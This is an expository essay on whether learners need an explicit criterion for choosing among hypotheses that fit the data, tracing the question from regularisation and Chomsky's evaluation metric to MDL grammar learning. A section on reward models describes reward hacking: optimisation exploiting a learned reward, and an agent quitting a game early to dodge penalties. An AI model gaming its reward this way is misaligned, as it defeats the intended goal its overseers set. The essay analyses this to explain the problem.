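# Do learning systems need an explicit criterion for choosing among hypotheses that fit the data? From Chomsky's evaluation metric to reward models

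## Why does fitting the data leave a choice?

A learner generalises when it goes from the cases it has seen to cases it has not. Any finite set of observations fits many general rules, so a learner that generalises must favour some of those rules over others. Machine-learning researchers call the basis for this preference the learner's inductive bias. Linguists have long asked whether somebody has to write that preference down, and Noam Chomsky proposed that children rank candidate grammars by a built-in measure. AI researchers now face the same question, because developers train language models on scores from a second model that has learned from human judgements.

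Suppose a learner observes that inputs of 1, 2 and 3 give outputs of 2, 4 and 6. The line y = 2x fits all three observations. So does the cubic y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At an input of 4 the product is 6, so the line gives 8 and the cubic gives 14. Multiplying the product by any number c gives a rule that still fits every observation, but its value at 4 is 8 + 6c, which can be any number.

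Each of these rules is a hypothesis the learner could choose. In other settings, the hypotheses are grammars, settings of the weights in a neural network, or functions that score answers. Fit is how well a hypothesis accounts for the data the learner has received. Here, every value of c fits perfectly, as measured by squared error. Inductive bias is whatever makes the learner choose one fitting hypothesis over another, whether or not it is stated. A selection criterion is a stated rule that ranks hypotheses by something beyond fit, such as "take the polynomial of lowest degree", which picks the line. Most people would pick the line too, though fit gives them no reason to prefer it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pressed this point in 1954. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) recounts his argument that even if we were assured that past patterns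 would continue, we would not know how to predict, because the past always contains several patterns.

### Restrict, rank or stop

The bluntest way to settle the choice is to forbid most of the hypotheses. A learner that considers only straight lines has only one hypothesis left after two of the three observations. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a larger example. A program learns which articles a user reads from four yes-or-no features, and it considers only rules that join features with "and". After seeing five of the 16 possible combinations, it predicts that the user will skip a music article that does not involve crime, though it has seen no such article. But if the user does read one, no hypothesis fits the data, and a single mislabelled example can also rule out every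 hypothesis.

A selection criterion keeps all the hypotheses and puts them in order. In practice it usually takes the form of a regulariser, a term in the training objective that penalises some hypotheses whatever their fit. Ridge regression, a standard method for linear models, minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖².

The left-hand term measures misfit over n observations. The right-hand term is the sum of the squared coefficients β multiplied by λ, a number the user sets. This criterion is fully explicit because somebody wrote it down before training, it gives every hypothesis a number, and anyone who reads the formula can work out which of two equally good fits the learner will choose. Besides breaking ties, a large λ makes the learner accept some misfit in return for smaller coefficients.

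Ridge regression does not necessarily select the line. With separate coefficients for a constant, x, x² and x³, and λ close to zero, fitting the three observations gives c ≈ −0.113 and a prediction of 7.32 at an input of 4. Small coefficients and low degree are both reasonable measures of simplicity, but here they give different predictions at the very next input.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), calls such preferences soft inductive biases. He argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because a flexible learner with a preference can generalise without them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on language models and linguistics, applies the same idea to language, arguing that the limits on what a large network can represent matter less than the soft constraints operating within those limits.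 Rawski and Heinz, to whom that paper replies, doubt that the distinction between soft and hard constraints makes sense.

A designer can also leave the preference unstated and let the training procedure select a hypothesis. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for neural networks, starts from some setting of the coefficients and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces error fastest. With no regulariser, if it starts from all-zero coefficients on the three observations, it ends at 7.32, the answer that ridge gave. Changing c alone does not alter the error, so gradient descent never moves in that direction. If it starts at the cubic that gives 14, it stays there because the error is already zero. For neural networks, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) lists initialisation, update rule, learning rate and stopping condition among the choices that lead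 to different minima. All of those minima reach the lowest training error, but many do badly on new data.

Early stopping is a borderline case. Practitioners often stop gradient descent before it reaches the best fit because later training can fit noise, and their objective contains no penalty. But in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved that in least-squares regression, if gradient descent starts from zero with a small enough step size, the coefficients after each step uniquely minimise the misfit plus a quadratic penalty βᵀQβ, where the matrix Q changes with the number of steps. The penalty is largest for directions in which the inputs vary little, and it weakens as training continues.

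Early stopping closely resembles ridge. For a direction in which the inputs have variance s, ridge with penalty λ keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the unpenalised fit, while gradient descent with tiny steps keeps 1 − e^(−ts) after time t. When λ and t are both 1, a direction of variance 1 keeps 50% under ridge and 63% under early stopping, and a direction of variance 0.1 keeps 9.1% and 9.5%. Ali and colleagues showed that with t = 1/λ, the expected error of the early-stopped coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) includes a simulation, with 40 observations and 100 coefficients, that is consistent with this resemblance. Early stopping helped when the ridge penalty was below about 0.31, but not at or above that value.

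Whether this makes early stopping a stated criterion is partly a matter of definition. The penalty is explicit only because three researchers derived it afterwards, and Q depends on the particular inputs, so nobody could have written it out as a ranking before seeing them. Still, choosing the stopping time has nearly the same effect as choosing λ. It seems fairest to call early stopping an implicit bias, meaning one that comes from the training process without appearing in the objective, whose explicit equivalent is known in one simple setting.

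### Some bias is unavoidable, but must anyone state it?

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias could not generalise. As Gordon and desJardins report in their 1995 survey of the subject, he used "bias" for whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another, apart from how well each agrees with the examples.

Counting the possible rules shows why he was right. Four yes-or-no features make 16 kinds of article and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules about which kinds the user reads. Five observations settle five of the 16 answers, which leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules that fit. For any kind of article the program has not seen, exactly 1,024 of these rules predict that the user will read it, and 1,024 predict that the user will not. A sixth observation halves the number of remaining rules but leaves them evenly split on every other unseen kind. A learner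 that gives all fitting rules an equal vote learns nothing about a kind of article until it has seen that kind. Prediction becomes possible only because Poole and Mackworth's restriction to "and" rules cuts the 65,536 candidates to 82.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) goes further with a result now called the no-free-lunch theorem. If we count only errors on cases outside the training set, then for any two learning algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many possible targets on which A beats B as on which B beats A. This holds even when A is cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, and B is "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst.

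In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, someone guesses each morning for three days whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing strategies. Every strategy makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one, so averaged over the eight histories it is wrong half the time. The general theorem has the same form. With two possible labels and a uniform average over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs it has not seen.

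The argument depends mostly on the uniform average, which critics attacked at once. Treating every labelling as equally likely means assuming that the label of each unseen case is a coin toss, however much data has come in. Wolpert answered that any other weighting also needs a justification, and that as many weightings favour A as favour B. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this raises the same problem again, with weightings in place of labellings, and that whoever assumes a uniform distribution must justify it. Their argument seems stronger. Wolpert's later restatement, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), is easier to accept. It gives a formula in which an algorithm's performance depends on an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry per possible target. Roughly, a learner does well to the extent that its bias suits the problems it is given.

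Evidence suggests that real problems are far from uniform. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure regularity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Among strings chosen uniformly at random, at most one in about 524,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. But Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels of most real datasets they tried to well below the length of a direct encoding. They also found that untrained language models with random weights already favour simple continuations of number sequences, although nobody wrote that preference down as a criterion.

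Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker version of the theorem that doesn't depend on a uniform average. It says that no algorithm that takes only data as input can succeed in every situation where some other such algorithm would, because any data-only learner has a bias that makes it fail in some learnable situations. They add that many standard methods are not data-only. A Bayesian learner, for example, also needs a prior probability distribution over hypotheses, and its output is undefined without one. One can then prove that the method does well relative to the assumptions its user supplied. This is how cross-validation can be better than anti-cross-validation without any guarantee about the world in general.

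Mitchell's argument and Wolpert's theorem don't show that a learner needs a stated criterion, because they concern the mapping from data to conclusions, and different programs can compute the same mapping. Ridge regression with a vanishing λ and gradient descent from zero both get 7.32 from the three observations. Only ridge regression contains a written preference, but the theorem applies to both. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a reason to state assumptions, since people can then examine and defend them. That reason concerns accountability and leaves open whether learners with unstated biases learn just as well.

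### Reward models

The same choice arises when a system learns what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage process. Developers first use human feedback to train a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score. They then use those scores to train another model, such as a chatbot, by trial and error.

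The feedback is often a comparison: a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. To turn such picks into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person will choose either one is 50%. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the probability that a person will choose it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Fitting the data therefore means agreeing with the recorded comparisons, and more than one reward function does so.

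Suppose people compare answers of one, two and three paragraphs, and their choices match rewards of 2, 4 and 6. The line r = 2x fits, where x is the number of paragraphs. The cubic r = 2x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits, and gives the same probability for every comparison they made. At four paragraphs, the line gives 8 and the cubic gives 2. Suppose the cubic is correct, so readers like more detail up to three paragraphs and dislike it beyond that. If the line is used only to predict people's choices, and one comparison in a hundred involves a longer answer, the mistake can lower its accuracy by at most one percentage point.

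If a chatbot is trained to write whatever the line scores highest, up to a limit of ten paragraphs, it will write ten. The line gives that answer 20, and the cubic gives it −484. The line's perfect record on short answers does not reveal this disagreement. When a hypothesis is used only for prediction, cases come up roughly as often as they normally occur, so rare disagreements between hypotheses stay rare. Optimisation changes which cases occur by favouring those with extreme scores, which may be far from anything people judged.

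Kaufmann and colleagues call the general problem reward hacking, where behaviour earns a high reward but misses the intended goal. One of their examples is an agent that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. That reward came from a designer, not from comparisons, and they present human feedback as a promising remedy, partly because people can keep judging new outputs as the trained model changes. Fresh comparisons would expose the ten-paragraph answers, but only if someone collected those comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues also acknowledge a continuing debate over whether a trained model might instead learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

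A preference for simple hypotheses does not guarantee protection either. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that networks with equal training performance can compute their outputs in different ways and so behave differently in new situations. They also cite a result from Bayesian statistics that, when data is limited, a simple solution can be favoured over a more complex one that fits better. They worry that the simple solution may be the misaligned one, as the line is in the example of the ten-paragraph answers.

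## What was Chomsky's evaluation metric?

Chomsky's evaluation metric was a proposed way of ranking grammars that fit the same sentences. A grammar is a finite set of rules that produces all the sentences of a language and nothing else. Many grammars produce the sentences that a linguist or a child has met so far but differ in which other sentences they produce. Chomsky first used a metric to choose among linguists' descriptions of a language. He later proposed that all children are born with the same metric.

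### From the linguist to the child

The idea goes back to Chomsky's 1951 master's thesis, published in 1979 as *Morphophonemics of Modern Hebrew*. The published text is a revision from December 1951, which according to *Chomsky 1951a and Chomsky 1951b* (2010) differs greatly from the thesis the university accepted six months earlier. In the revision, Chomsky assumed that he already knew which Hebrew sentences were grammatical, and looked for the most economical rules that would produce exactly those. He counted a shorter grammar as simpler. If two grammars were equally short, he chose the one that derived sentences in fewer steps on average. He also insisted on fixing the notation in advance, since otherwise a linguist could shorten any grammar by inventing an abbreviation for it.

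Even then, Chomsky could not find the simplest grammar. The rules had to apply in some order, and he could show only that swapping any two neighbouring rules would make the grammar more complex. A grammar of 20 rules has 19 such swaps to check, but about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. He called his result a "relative maximum" and acknowledged that a larger rearrangement might produce a simpler grammar.

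In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky asked how much a theory of language should do for a linguist who has collected a body of sentences. A discovery procedure would mechanically produce a grammar from the sentences. A decision procedure would determine whether a proposed grammar was the best one for those sentences. An evaluation procedure would determine which of two proposed grammars was better for them. Chomsky thought it unreasonable to demand more than an evaluation procedure. On this view, it does not matter whether the linguist found a grammar by method or by guesswork.

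Chomsky presented most of the careful linguists of the time as pursuing discovery procedures. Newmeyer, in *Complexity and Relative Complexity in Generative Grammar*, doubts this was fair, because very few of them would have said they were building a theory of a language. Two of them, the Voegelins, complained in 1963 that such arguments distorted history.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky moved the choice of grammar from the linguist to the child. He argued that a child who can learn a language needs a way to represent speech, a way to represent sentence structure, a limited class of possible grammars, and a way to work out what each grammar implies about each sentence. Fifth, the child needs a method for selecting one of the presumably infinitely many permitted grammars that fit the data. Berwick takes this requirement, condition (v), as his starting point in *Mind the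 Gap*. Formally, the method is a function m that assigns each grammar a whole number, its value.

Chomsky therefore proposed both a restriction on the hypotheses and a ranking of those that remained. He accepted that the data might be so rich, and the permitted class so small, that only one grammar would fit, in which case the child would need no metric. But he found it hard to imagine how this would work in detail, and every concrete theory he knew of allowed conflicting grammars that fit the same data.

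The metric also became a hypothesis about how people acquire language. Chomsky compared choosing a measure of simplicity to determining the value of a physical constant. Linguists can observe roughly what children hear and what grammars they end up with, and the right measure is the one that selects those grammars given what the children heard. A measure that selects grammars children do not acquire is wrong, however elegant those grammars look. Chomsky did not suppose that children consciously compare grammars.

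### Counting symbols

Length is the obvious thing to measure, but Chomsky (2021), in *Simplicity and the form of grammars*, uses a small example to show why a plain count fails. In his notation, X → YW means that the sequence YW can replace the symbol X. He compares two grammars of two rules each:

- X → YWB and X → YW
- X → BWY and X → YW

Each grammar has seven symbols, not counting the arrows. In the first, B is optional and comes at the end. English verb phrases work this way, since "read the book" can stand alone or be followed by "in the library". In the second grammar, adding B also reverses the other two symbols, as though English speakers had to say "in the library the book read" whenever they mentioned the place. Linguists do not expect to find a language like that, but counting symbols gives both grammars the same score.

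Chomsky's solution was to abbreviate first and count afterwards. Parentheses mark a symbol as optional, so the first grammar becomes

X → YW(B),

which has four symbols. The notation offers no way to shorten the second grammar, so its score stays at seven.

Logic alone does not favour parentheses over other abbreviations. Someone could define X → YW~B to mean "either YW, or the same symbols backwards with B in front". With the tilde and without parentheses, the second grammar would have four symbols and the first would have seven. Both notations are consistent, and a computer could count symbols in either. A linguist has to find out which patterns human learners pick up to choose between them.

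*Aspects* illustrates this with the English verb phrase, which begins with a tense, optionally followed by a modal such as "will", a form of "have" and a form of "be", in that order. The three optional elements allow eight combinations. Listing them separately takes 20 symbols, while one rule with parentheses around the optional elements takes four. Chomsky then constructed a different list of six sequences, also 20 symbols long in total, that parentheses cannot shorten. Its four longest sequences are rotations of one another, so moving the first element of one to the end gives the next.

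If children's minds use a notation that includes parentheses, a child who has heard only some of the eight English combinations should infer the rest. A child who has heard "yesterday John arrived" and "John arrived yesterday" should not infer "arrived yesterday John", even though it completes the rotation. A notation with a special sign for rotation would give the opposite prediction. The choice of notation is therefore a factual claim about learners that children's behaviour could disprove.

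Simplicity can be measured only after choosing a notation. Katzir, O'Donnell and Rasin (2021), in their *Introduction to the special issue on simplicity in grammar learning*, argue that this helps cognitive scientists rather than making simplicity too subjective to be useful. If the patterns that children learn easily are short in one notation and long in another, that is evidence about how people represent language.

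The metric risks circularity because a linguist can pick whatever notation gives the known facts a short description. Chomsky answered in 1965 that the full set of conventions has to work for the whole grammar, and that success in other languages can justify it. Conventions that a linguist adopts to explain English auxiliaries can therefore fail elsewhere. This answer is good in principle, but linguists seldom test conventions this way. At the time, Chomsky knew of only one attempt to evaluate a fairly large part of a grammar, his own work on Hebrew. In 2021 he still described the parenthesis convention as well confirmed, but he illustrated it with English phrases and cited no experiment.

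Berwick's use of length depends less on exact counts. With three optional elements, listing every combination takes eight rules, and with ten it takes 1,024. A grammar that marks optional elements with parentheses needs one rule in either case. Berwick treats an exponential gap like this as a sign that the longer grammar is little more than a list of the data. He then uses the same test to compare whole theories. In a question such as "Who did John kiss?", the word "who" stands far from its usual place after "kiss". Generalized phrase structure grammar, a theory of the 1980s, recorded the displaced word in the label of every phrase in between. Berwick argues that in the worst case this takes exponentially more rules than moving the word. His comparison goes further than Chomsky allowed in 1965, when he insisted that the metric could rank grammars only within a single theory.

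### Why linguists stopped using it

Few linguists calculated the metric. Newmeyer quotes Mark Aronoff's judgement that it was "more honored in the breach than in the observance" and that nobody found a useful concrete version. It lasted longest in phonology, the study of sound patterns, but phonologists had trouble deciding what to count. An analysis with fewer rules might need more features (properties, such as voicing, that distinguish one sound from another).

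According to Newmeyer, the last serious attempt came in the final chapter of Chomsky and Morris Halle's *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968). It relied on markedness, the idea that some properties of sounds are expected and others are not. For example, speakers usually round their lips for back vowels such as the one in "boot". Under Chomsky and Halle's conventions, a back vowel gets no penalty for being rounded but does get one for being unrounded. Two sound systems with equally many features could therefore have different scores. As with parentheses, the scores depended mostly on assumptions about what languages are normally like, and very little on the counting.

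Then the format of grammars changed. During the 1970s phonologists developed several new kinds of representation, and a measure designed for one kind of rule did not apply to the others. In syntax, the older rules had allowed absurd structures, such as a noun phrase made of a verb and a prepositional phrase. Linguists replaced them with X-bar theory, in which every phrase has a head of its own type, so a noun phrase must contain a noun. This excluded many bad grammars outright, leaving fewer to rank. Chomsky had already written in 1965 that tightening the restrictions on grammars was generally more promising than refining the metric.

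Generative semanticists, who derived sentences directly from representations of their meaning, had a different kind of simplicity in mind. They argued in the early 1970s that their theory was better because it needed fewer kinds of machinery. Chomsky replied that the number of grammars a theory left open to the learner was what mattered, so a more elaborate theory could be an improvement if it left the child fewer to choose from. His reply seems right about learning, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular piece of extra machinery exists.

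By the early 1980s Chomsky had moved to principles-and-parameters theory, in which all languages share fixed principles and differ in the values of certain parameters. One proposed parameter determines whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. A child learns the grammar by setting these parameters. Neither value of a parameter takes more symbols to write than the other, so counting symbols cannot rank the resulting grammars.

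Newmeyer reports that Chomsky wrote in 1980 that the picture of a child testing grammars against a metric was a "metaphor" that people should not take too seriously. Some later writers concluded that the child needs no metric, because the child's mind grows a single grammar.

That conclusion does not follow, because a finite set of grammars can still be very large. Thirty yes-or-no parameters allow 2³⁰ grammars, just over a billion. The linguist Howard Lasnik has argued that relabelling rules as parameters does not by itself make learning easier. If a grammar may contain or lack each of 30 optional rules, there are also 2³⁰ possible grammars, and calling the rules parameters removes none of them. Parameters do help if there are fewer of them than there were possible rules. They also help if the child regularly hears sentences that reveal each setting separately, since the child can then make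 30 yes-or-no choices instead of choosing among a billion grammars at once.

Sentences often fit more than one grammar. The psycholinguist Janet Dean Fodor (2021), in *Language learnability*, gives the example "Puppies love children", which fits ordinary English word order but also fits a language like German, where the verb comes second and the object can come first. A child who mistook English for that kind of language would accept "Cookies love children" to mean that children love cookies. English-speaking children rarely, if ever, make this mistake, so something must guide them away from it. Fodor concludes that learners almost certainly still need some kind of evaluation measure, though linguists now hardly mention it.

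Chomsky still includes a selection procedure in his account of universal grammar, the inborn endowment for language. In 2021 he wrote that universal grammar must specify a class of possible languages and a procedure that picks the correct grammar, or set of grammars, given the relevant data. He has changed his mind about much of the rest. He now looks favourably on a proposal by Ian Roberts that parameters are not inborn but emerge in predictable ways as the child learns.

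### What took its place

One successor to the metric came from a case in which it selects the wrong grammar. Suppose that speakers sometimes change X to Y, but only before A. A rule with this restriction mentions X, Y and A, while a rule without it mentions only X and Y. The metric selects the shorter rule, which allows everything the child hears but also forms that no speaker uses. If nobody corrects the child, no later sentence will reveal the mistake.

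François Dell described this problem for optional sound changes in 1981. Robert Berwick generalized the remedy in 1985, and it became known as the Subset Principle. If two grammars fit the data and one allows only some of the sentences the other allows, the learner should choose the more restrictive one. This is because a learner who receives no corrections can discover from new sentences that its grammar is too narrow, but not that it is too broad.

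Used alone, the Subset Principle has the opposite problem of being too restrictive. The smallest language that fits the data contains only the sentences the child has already heard, so the principle works only if no permitted grammar generates exactly that language. Katzir and colleagues point to a later fix, minimum description length, which minimizes the length of the grammar plus the length of the data when described using that grammar.

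The principle also requires the learner to know which grammars allow only a subset of the sentences that another allows. No algorithm can determine this for every pair of context-free grammars, whose rules replace a single symbol regardless of its neighbours. This is less of a problem if there are finitely many grammars, since the answers could in principle be inborn. In 1987 Manzini and Wexler proposed that the more restrictive value of each parameter might be the default.

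But parameters interact. Fodor and her colleagues built a simplified set of artificial languages to study learning, and found that no single parameter could predict more than 42% of the subset relations between grammars. A child who followed the default for each parameter separately could still end up with a grammar that was too broad. It is uncertain how far the 42% figure applies to real languages, but single parameters are unlikely to predict subset relations better there than in a simplified set.

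Fodor's own proposal has no separate ranking of grammars. To understand speech, children, like adults, fit each word into a structure as they hear it. When a child's current grammar has no place for the next word, the child searches an inborn stock of "treelets", small pieces of sentence structure, for one that fills the gap. For example, a French child might hear "Pierre compte souvent ses poulets" ("Pierre often counts his chickens"). After the verb the child expects an object, but hears the adverb "souvent". Only the treelet in which the verb has moved to the left of the adverb can accommodate it, so the child adopts that treelet and learns that French verbs can move this way. If several treelets fit, the child chooses among them using the usual preferences of sentence processing, including a preference for structures with fewer added parts.

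This proposal is closer to an unstated inductive bias than anything in *Aspects* is. It holds that children come to prefer some grammars to others because of how they process sentences, which they would need to do anyway. Fodor cites simulations in which such learners reached the right grammar faster than learners who guess a grammar and then test it.

But the same preferences can mislead. On hearing "While Mary was mending the sock fell off her lap", people tend to take the sock as the thing Mary was mending, which leaves "fell" without a subject. An adult goes back and tries again, but a child might conclude that English allows speakers to leave subjects out. Fodor replies that such sentences are rare and that a treelet gains only a little strength each time it is used successfully, so the correct treelets should end up strongest. She says that this still needs testing. On the subset problem,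 she gives one pair of parameters for which processing preferences favour the narrower grammar, and hopes that the same holds for others.

Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, from his 2016 book, deals with a narrower choice. English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but some, such as "take" and "go", do not. The principle concerns how many exceptions there can be before a learner should give up the rule and memorise every verb.

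Yang built on a convention already in the Hebrew thesis. Suppose X becomes Y before A and Z everywhere else. If 30 different sounds can follow X, writing a separate rule for each, such as XA → YA, takes 30 rules and 120 symbols. Giving the exception first and then a general rule for everything else takes only five symbols. Chomsky calls this convention the elsewhere condition and names irregular verbs as one of its many uses.

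The convention saves symbols, but Yang considered the time it takes to use. On his account, a speaker goes through the exceptions before applying the general rule, so every regular verb has to wait until the speaker has checked them all. If there are too many exceptions, it is faster on average to memorise all the verbs and search the list from the most common to the least. Yang assumed that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. He then derived a limit. A rule that could apply to N items survives only if the number of exceptions is at most

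N / ln N,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For 100 verbs the limit is 100/4.61, or about 21.7, so the rule can have at most 21 exceptions. At this limit, search takes roughly as long with the rule as without it. In Yang's approximation, searching a list of all 100 verbs takes about 22 steps on average, while applying the rule to a regular verb requires checking 21 exceptions first. The tolerated share of exceptions falls as vocabulary grows. A rule over ten verbs can have four exceptions (40%), but a rule over 1,000 verbs can have only 144 (about 14%). A young child with a small vocabulary can therefore adopt a rule with a proportion of exceptions that would be too high for an adult.

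Chomsky describes the principle as highly successful in explaining when speakers extend a rule to new words. He has published with Yang on language acquisition, so his assessment is not independent. The principle's main advantage over symbol counting is that it gives a definite number, which researchers can compare with what children do.

The number still depends on which items the learner groups together. A rule with 25 exceptions among 100 verbs fails, because the limit is 21. But if 22 of the exceptions belong to a group of 30 verbs that sound alike, a learner who sets that group aside has 70 verbs left with three exceptions. The limit for 70 verbs is 16, so the rule passes. The learner can use Yang's formula to test the rule under either grouping, but first needs some reason to consider one grouping and not the other.

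## What should an explicit criterion measure?

Choosing grammars by counting their symbols favours ones that are too permissive, while the Subset Principle favours ones that are too restrictive. In *Approaching explanatory adequacy in phonology using Minimum Description Length*, Rasin, Berger and colleagues (2021) describe how a learner that minimises only the length of its grammar can end up with one empty word and, for each sound in the language, an optional rule that inserts that sound anywhere. This grammar is very short, but it produces every possible sequence of those sounds, including the words the learner has heard. A learner that considers only fit instead ends up with a list of the words it has heard.

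Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, measures both permissiveness and length in bits, or binary digits. Suppose someone has to transmit the data to another person and may transmit a hypothesis first to make the job easier. MDL selects the hypothesis H that minimises the length of the whole message,

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and |D:H| is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has the hypothesis. A grammar that permits everything has a small |H|, but the sender must then spell out the data almost from scratch. A list makes the data easy to state but is itself long.

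### A worked example

Suppose the data are strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The number n is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

A recursive grammar for these strings needs only two rules, S → aSb and S → ab. To produce aaabbb, a speaker uses S → aSb twice and then S → ab. If both rules are equally likely at each step, each choice takes one bit to record, so a string with n a's takes n bits. The average is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 bits per string.

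A random grammar picks a, b or "end" with equal probability at every step. Recording a choice among three options takes log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. A string with n a's and n b's needs 2n + 1 choices. The average is five choices, so the random grammar needs an average of 5 × log₂3, or about 7.9 bits, per string.

Suppose that the recursive grammar takes 30 bits to state and the random grammar takes 12. A learner that compares only the lengths of the grammars will choose the random one, however much data it receives. Under MDL, the random grammar still has a slightly lower total after three average strings, at 35.8 bits against 36.0. After four, the recursive grammar has the lower total, at 38.0 bits against 43.7, and the gap keeps growing with more strings.

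The learner could also list the five shortest strings. They contain 30 letters and need five end markers, so at 1.58 bits a symbol the list takes about 55 bits. It covers no other strings, and on average one string in 32 is longer than any on the list. Until a longer string appears, the list fits better than the recursive grammar because it gives no probability to longer strings, so a learner that looked only at fit would choose it. But even with the best possible code for the five strings, the list saves only 0.046 bits a string. It would take about 556 strings to make up for its extra length, and the chance that all of them would be on the list is about one in 46 million.

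Ridge regression also adds a penalty to the misfit, but the user has to choose the penalty's weight. MDL in principle needs no such setting, because it measures both terms in bits.

### The same criterion in terms of probability

An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. The length of the data given the hypothesis is therefore −log₂ P(D|H), where P(D|H) is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Similarly, a learner can treat a hypothesis that takes |H| bits to state as having a prior probability of 2^(−|H|), meaning its probability before any data arrive. These priors add up to no more than 1 as long as no hypothesis's code is the beginning of another's. Then

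|H| + |D:H| = −log₂ [P(H) × P(D|H)].

The hypothesis with the shortest total description therefore has the largest product of prior and likelihood, which by Bayes' theorem makes it the most probable hypothesis given the data. In the example, the 18-bit difference in length means that the learner initially treats the random grammar as 2¹⁸, or 262,144, times more probable than the recursive one. Each average string shifts the odds towards the recursive grammar by a factor of about 61. Three such strings shift them by a factor of about 224,000, so the recursive grammar becomes more probable only after the fourth.

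MDL counts only the shortest way of deriving the data from a grammar, while a Bayesian learner adds up the probabilities of all the ways. Rasin and colleagues note this difference but treat the two approaches as essentially the same for their purposes. The equivalence also means that MDL needs a prior, since designing a code for hypotheses amounts to choosing one.

A child might plausibly use such a code without any special machinery. Katzir (2014), in *A cognitively plausible model for grammar induction*, points out that any speaker must store a grammar and use it to analyse sentences. Beyond that, the child only has to consider a second grammar and compare the total memory that each grammar and its analysis of the input take up. Katzir therefore proposes MDL as the default assumption about how children learn, but he found very little evidence on whether they use it. In some experiments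 people have more trouble learning concepts that take longer to describe, while others suggest that different factors also matter.

### Learning sound rules from lists of words

Rasin and Katzir (2016), in *On Evaluation Metrics in Optimality Theory*, built an MDL learner for a theory in which languages rank conflicting constraints on pronunciation, and speakers use the form that best satisfies the highest-ranked ones. French speakers know they can drop the final l of "table" but not the l of "parle" ("speak"), and English speakers know that the puff of air after the first sound of "cat" is predictable. The learner acquired both kinds of knowledge by inferring the words' stored forms, the constraints and their ranking from pronounced words alone.

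Rasin and colleagues' 2021 learner infers ordered rules instead. In one simulation, they gave it 91 words modelled on French, including 33 pairs such as "tabl" and "tab", without telling it that any words were related. It inferred one stored form for each pair and an optional rule that deletes l or r after consonants such as b and t.

Allowing deletion after any sound would have made the grammar 7.5 bits shorter. But the learner would then have needed an extra bit for each l or r to record whether the speaker had dropped it, even in words such as "final" where speakers never do. This would have made the description of the data 2,700 bits longer. Rasin and colleagues multiplied the length of the data by 50, as if the learner had heard every word 50 times. Even with one hearing of each word, the restricted rule would have shortened the description of the data by 54 bits, far more than the 7.5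 bits it added to the grammar.

They also multiplied the length of the lexicon by 20 in this simulation, and what this factor represents is less clear. The search did not converge with the settings they used elsewhere, and they were not sure why.

Rasin and colleagues then added "sabl" ("sand") but left out "sab". The learner kept its rule and so correctly allowed "sab", which the Subset Principle would have ruled out. Under MDL, every further "sabl" takes one bit to record that the speaker kept the l. If "sab" never turns up, these bits add up until it is shorter overall to mark "sabl" as an exception. The absence of "sab" is therefore weak evidence at first that speakers avoid it, but becomes strong evidence after many uses of "sabl".

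Another simulation used 250 words, each combining one of 25 English stems with one of ten endings, such as "rents" and "kontrolz". The words had no marked boundary between stem and ending. The learner found the boundaries, stored a single ending "-z", and inferred a rule that changes z to s after consonants such as t. Storing "-z" and "-s" separately would have made the grammar 32.7 bits shorter, but each word would have required a choice among 11 endings instead of ten, which takes about 0.14 bits more. Because each word was counted ten times, the rule saved 344 bits in encoding the words. If each had been counted once, it would have saved 34.4 bits, barely more than the 32.7 it added to the grammar.

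The learner also worked out the order in which rules apply. English speakers insert a vowel in "crosses" before they apply the rule that changes z to s, so the z no longer touches the s of "cross" and doesn't change. Rasin and colleagues made a second version of the data with the order reversed, which gave "krosis". The learner inferred the right order in both cases. The two grammars were exactly the same length, but each order produced only one of the two sets of words, so the learner chose between them by their fit to the data.

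In a simulation with 65 words based on Catalan, the learner inferred a rule that deleted consonants in more contexts than the original rule. The two rules were equally long and fitted the words equally well, so MDL did not favor either.

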